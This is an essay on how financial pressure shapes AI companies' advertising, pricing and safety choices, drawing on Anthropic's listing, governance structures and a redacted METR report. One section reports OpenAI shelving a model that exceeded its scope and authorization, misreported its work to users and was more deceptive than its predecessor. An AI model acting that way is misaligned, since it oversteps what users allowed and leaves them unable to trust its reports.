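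Advertising paid for a search engine that billions of people use free, so it did not make the product useless, despite the founders' fear. The danger grew once users had few alternatives. In 2024 the US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His ruling cites an internal Google study from 2020 that found the company would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. The study doesn't show that Google did this. Google was not short of cash, so weak competition can remove the penalty for poor quality even at a company with very patient investors.

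An experiment at Pandora, an online radio service, shows why a company in a hurry might show too many ads. Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov (2018) reported that Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to hear different numbers of ads for 21 months. Those who heard more ads listened less, and some bought an ad-free subscription. Over the full 21 months, listening fell about three times as much as a one-month test would have shown.

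On 26 March 2026, less than seven weeks after it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, OpenAI reported that the advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust. If ChatGPT's users react as slowly as Pandora's listeners did, the early figures could look good while people gradually lose interest. A company that must show higher revenue next quarter has less reason to wait for longer-term results.

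There is much less evidence that AI companies have lowered quality to save money. Many Claude users complained of worse answers in August and September 2025 and suspected this was the reason. Anthropic blamed three technical faults and said it never reduces quality because of demand or the load on its computers. Customers who pay for each use can switch to a rival if answers get worse. Multi-year contracts with a minimum spend make Anthropic's income more dependable, but they also make switching harder, which weakens customers' main protection against lower quality.

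### Four companies with different funding

If the need for cash mainly determined what AI companies sell, companies with different funding should behave differently. Alphabet pays for much of its AI from profits, though Axios reported in June 2026 that the company also planned to raise $80 billion. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that lets anyone download its models, relied in 2025 on money from its founder's hedge fund.

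| Company | Funding | Advertising | Prices and limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Mostly profits | In AI search summaries | Limited image generation in late 2025 |
| Anthropic | Customers and share sales, listed since November 2026 | Promises none in Claude | Weekly limits in 2025, discounts for long contracts |
| OpenAI | Customers and private investors | In ChatGPT since February 2026 | Limited Sora in late 2025, cut prices in 2026 |
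| DeepSeek | Founder's hedge fund in 2025 | None in 2025 | Raised and then cut prices in September 2025 |

Whether an AI company sells advertising is more closely tied to its type of customer than to its type of funding. Alphabet and OpenAI each serve a huge number of people who pay nothing. Anthropic promises to keep Claude free of advertisements, but it gets about four-fifths of its revenue from usage fees, so the promise costs it much less than it would cost OpenAI. Anthropic also made nearly all the decisions in the table before its listing, so those decisions aren't yet evidence of how daily trading in its shares affects what it sells.

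In September 2025, DeepSeek raised and then cut its prices without any change in its funding. It ended its off-peak discounts early in the month, then cut prices by more than half at the end of the month, after a new model made long texts cheaper to process. DeepSeek also has less power over its customers than the other three, because any company with enough chips can download its models and sell access to them. If DeepSeek raised its prices too far or filled its answers with advertising, customers could use the same model from another supplier.

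## Does the demand for cash change how carefully AI is developed?

Customers can leave a supplier that raises its prices, but they can rarely see how carefully a laboratory tested a model before releasing it. Investors can't easily see it either. Critics therefore expect a company that needs cash to economise on safety. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Safety work uses money, computing power and time now.
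2. It prevents accidents that might never have happened, so investors can hardly tell useful testing from waste.
3. A rival may release a similar model first and take the customers.
4. A manager judged on current results therefore does too little safety work.

"Too little" can mean less than patient shareholders would want or less than the public would want. Suppose a laboratory could test a model for two more months. The delay would cost shareholders $2 billion in lost sales and make a serious accident one percentage point less likely. The accident would do $600 billion of harm. The table shows what the delay is worth, depending on how much of that harm the company would have to bear.

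| | Company bears $300 billion | Company bears $100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value to everyone | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Value to owners who keep their shares | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Value to owners who sell half their shares first | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

If the company would bear $300 billion, patient owners would accept the delay, but owners about to sell half their shares would not. The lost sales would lower the share price immediately, while nobody could see that the AI model was safer. This reasoning applies Stein's model of short-sighted managers to testing. If the company would bear only $100 billion, even the most patient owners would release the AI model early, so impatient investors would not be to blame for the harm.

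Competition has a similar effect. If a rival launched during the two months and raised the cost of waiting to $4 billion, patient owners would release early in both cases. A laboratory owned by a charity would face the same competition.

There are too few AI laboratories to test statistically whether financial pressure makes them less careful, but economists have studied safety in ordinary workplaces. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017) found higher injury rates at US companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed or comfortably beat them. Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw (2021) found that injuries fell after private equity funds bought listed companies, but not after they bought private ones. Both results suggest that pressure from the stock market can make work more dangerous. They may not apply to AI, because injuries to a company's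 own staff are frequent and well recorded, while AI companies worry most about rare accidents that could harm outsiders.

### Why carelessness can be expensive

A serious accident could cost an AI company's shareholders a great deal. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst treats the danger from models that act on their own as an operational risk. An accident could bring lawsuits and tighter regulation, and businesses could lose trust in the product. On this view, investors who want profits should also want safety, especially at Anthropic, whose brand depends on it.

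Business customers pay for some kinds of safety. A bank will probably notice if an agent changes files without permission, and it will stop using that agent. It has much less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger make a weapon. Revenue from customers therefore gives developers more reason to make models reliable than to protect people who aren't customers.

Even a large and foreseeable loss doesn't always make managers careful. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and the grounding that followed cost the company roughly $20 billion. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that financial pressure to compete with Airbus had affected the aircraft's development.

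Insurers often charge risky companies higher premiums, but they may be unable to do this for the worst AI accidents. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover such an accident. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so someone else would bear any harm beyond that.

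Listing adds a legal duty to disclose risks. People who buy shares in a US offering can sue over an important error or omission in the prospectus, and the company can be liable even if the mistake was honest. This gives companies a strong reason to mention every danger. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One risk Anthropic discloses is that its models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

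A company can disclose a danger without trying to reduce it, and the disclosure then helps protect the company from lawsuits. Disclosure law also protects buyers of shares rather than the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic's filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

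### What a public benefit corporation must do

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, US companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's stated purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...". It must balance that purpose against "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

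Delaware law, under which both companies are incorporated, does not set how much weight directors must give each interest. Directors meet their duty to balance the interests if they are informed, have no personal conflict, and make a decision that some sensible person could approve. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and at a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 20 November 2026, $2 million bought about 22,650 shares, so many funds could sue. A person harmed by a model could not use this rule if they owned no shares.

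The status mostly permits directors to delay a model and lose sales, because they can defend the decision by pointing to the public purpose, but little compels them to delay it. Anthropic has written that the form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders", and it set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to supply some of that accountability. Axios suggested that the company's legal status might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Anthropic sold them above its planned price range, so demand outweighed any such discount.

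The trust's members, who elect most of Anthropic's directors, have no financial stake in the company. Because the founders hold enough of the vote to decide most other matters, outside shareholders have little formal power to make the company hurry.

Employees can still feel pressure from the share price, because they own many of the shares. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The people who could overrule it may care a great deal about safety, but they would also lose the most money if the share price fell.

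OpenAI's rules are stricter on paper. Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint and remove the company's directors, and the foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The attorney general therefore has some power to hold OpenAI to its promises. But when OpenAI reorganised, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and most of the foundation's wealth was its stake in the company.

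A board with formal power over a company can still fail to restrain it if the staff can leave. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to go to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, which may have given them a reason to want him back, but they may also have trusted Altman more than the board.

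Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School on companies that let a guardian of their mission override investors. The paper identifies only three: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which has accused its owner, Unilever, of dismissing its chief executive for supporting the brand's political activism. Two of the three arrangements have already broken down at least once. Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are a reason not to rely solely on the documents that set up these arrangements.

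### Two decisions in February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic loosened one safety commitment and accepted losses to keep another. On 24 February, it removed its commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. It replaced the commitment with goals it called ambitious but non-binding, along with regular risk reports and some outside review. That month it also raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

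*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* links the two events and points out that Anthropic had loosened its policy before, each time at a higher valuation. SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. But Anthropic's valuation had risen with every recent funding round, so any policy change would have come at a higher valuation than the last. Investor pressure could explain the change, but competition could explain it equally well, since a company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one.

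In the other case, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, as Nolan reports.

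Anthropic lists this dispute among its risk factors, acknowledging that limits on how people use its models can reduce its income. It warns investors of "significant reputational harm" even if it wins, and says that customers may delay or abandon purchases. Investors still valued Anthropic at $965 billion three months later, so any concerns they had about the dispute did not outweigh the company's growth. The defence contract was worth at most $200 million, and the episode doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a similar refusal cost it a tenth of its revenue.

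### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

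This counts against the strongest version of the argument, that a company needing cash releases whatever it has. OpenAI was trying to raise money from investors that month and was about to hold its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome.

However, the decision probably cost OpenAI little. If the new model would have raised the company's revenue, about $10 billion a quarter, by 5%, each month of delay cost about $170 million, less than half a percent of the $45 billion of cash it expected to use in 2026. OpenAI kept selling the older GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

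Paying customers would also have noticed the faults. A business does not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI might therefore have held the model back even if it cared only about sales. A harder case would be a model that customers loved but that failed a test for dangers to other people.

OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. That may well be true, but only the company knows when it would otherwise have released each model, and attributing a delay to safety sounds better than attributing it to technical trouble. Outsiders would learn more if OpenAI published its pass marks in advance, then reported every model that failed or narrowly passed.

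### What happened when the laboratories called for a slowdown

In September 2026, Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other industry leaders called for slower AI development. On 14 September, shares in Nvidia fell 3.3%, AMD 4%, and memory makers Micron and Sandisk about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). A fund that tracks large Nasdaq companies fell 0.5%. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* reported that the Nasdaq fell 1%.

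Chip shares fell slightly further than the market, as expected if a slowdown would reduce chip sales. Nvidia did about 2.8 percentage points worse than the fund. If investors thought a slowdown would halve Nvidia's value, a gap of that size means they had raised the probability of a slowdown by only about 6 percentage points. They may have doubted that the companies were serious about slowing down, or that they could agree to do it.

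These are also suppliers' share prices. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed at the time, so nobody can observe how the call affected the value of the laboratories that made it. Two months later, investors paid more than the planned price for Anthropic's shares, so they evidently did not expect Amodei's views to ruin the company.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes clear in its prospectus that it will not slow down alone. He also reads the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't. Amodei has since proposed a legal limit on how fast that process can go.

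A company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first without contradicting itself. In the earlier example, the delay cost $2 billion if rivals also waited and $4 billion if they did not, so patient owners would support a rule for all laboratories but release early without one. A company that proposes such a rule may be sincere, but it gives up little until a law or an agreement applies. A rule could also benefit a company that is ahead by making it harder for rivals to catch up.

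### METR's redacted report

Anthropic gave METR, the evaluator that ran the trials with programmers, wide access to internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) contrasted this finding with the September calls for a slowdown.

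Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers.

That reason serves both safety and profit. Publishing a faster way to do research might intensify the race, and it would also give away an advantage worth a great deal to shareholders. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, calls the material "highly commercially sensitive" in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a UK House of Commons committee, and refuses to give the committee an unredacted copy. White accepts that this makes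 METR's work hard to verify and calls it a trade-off.

How Anthropic treats people who can't compete with it would help separate the two motives. If it showed the evidence in confidence to government experts, fear of helping rivals would explain the redactions well. If it refused them too, a wish to avoid scrutiny would seem more likely. A parliamentary committee is an imperfect test because it holds the government and companies to account in public.

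An earlier report by Anthropic gives more reason for concern. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

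The public statement was defensible, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it left readers more confident than the company was. If Anthropic wanted to reassure anyone, it was probably regulators or the public rather than investors, because faster progress is good news for anyone betting on growth. For the same reason, the fact that METR published its finding two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading doesn't show that the company was willing to upset investors.

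### Are warnings about AI a form of marketing?

Faster progress can alarm the public and attract investors at the same time, and some critics think the companies know it. Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology and turns them into dangers. He was mainly complaining about academics and journalists, but others have since applied the idea to the companies themselves, arguing that a company that warns its product could end the world is also claiming that the product is immensely powerful.

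Such a warning could raise a share price even if investors took the danger seriously. Suppose a laboratory will be worth $10 trillion if its AI transforms the economy and $500 billion if it doesn't, and that a transformative AI has a one-in-four chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves the shares worthless. If investors see a 10% chance of transformation, the laboratory is worth $1.2 trillion:

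0.1 × 0.75 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.2

If a frightening warning persuades investors that the chance is 20%, the value rises to $1.9 trillion. They will then pay 58% more, while believing that a catastrophe is twice as likely.

This shows that warnings could work as marketing, but not that companies issue them for that purpose. Evidence of that purpose would include private messages in which executives dismissed the dangers they described in public, or warnings that grew stronger before each funding round and weaker afterwards. A company would also look suspicious if it often talked about extinction, which makes its product sound powerful, but kept quiet about ordinary faults that make it sound poor.

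The private messages known so far point the other way. Court filings include an email that Altman sent to Elon Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought almost certainly not. Even this email went to somebody with money, and Musk later became a donor. But the worry is much older than these companies. Alan Turing, who had no financial stake in AI, suggested in 1951 that machines would eventually take control.

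People with something to lose issue the same warnings. In September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing its listing, a researcher left the company and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). A colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Neither statement would obviously help the company sell its shares.

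That prospectus should be the best place to look for marketing to investors, but Mills and Mowshowitz read it differently. Mills considers its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz compares it with Anthropic's other statements and finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Both can be right, since the document is extreme compared with other prospectuses but milder than what Anthropic says elsewhere. If the company thought talk of extinction sold shares, it passed up its best opportunity to use it, although its lawyers may have had more influence on the wording than its marketing staff.

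The financial cost of warning about extinction is harder to judge than it seems. Chip shares fell in September, but the leaders had asked for a slowdown as well as describing a danger, and the request alone could explain the fall. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department cost it government business, but the dispute was over limits on use, which a company could impose without mentioning extinction. These episodes are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for its principles, but weaker evidence of why it talks about extinction.

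The charge that AI companies use safety warnings as hype is most convincing when a company gives no evidence for its warning. If a laboratory says a model is too dangerous to release but shows nobody the test results, investors may credit the model with abilities it lacks. Outside evaluators can check such a claim if the company lets them publish enough for others to judge it.
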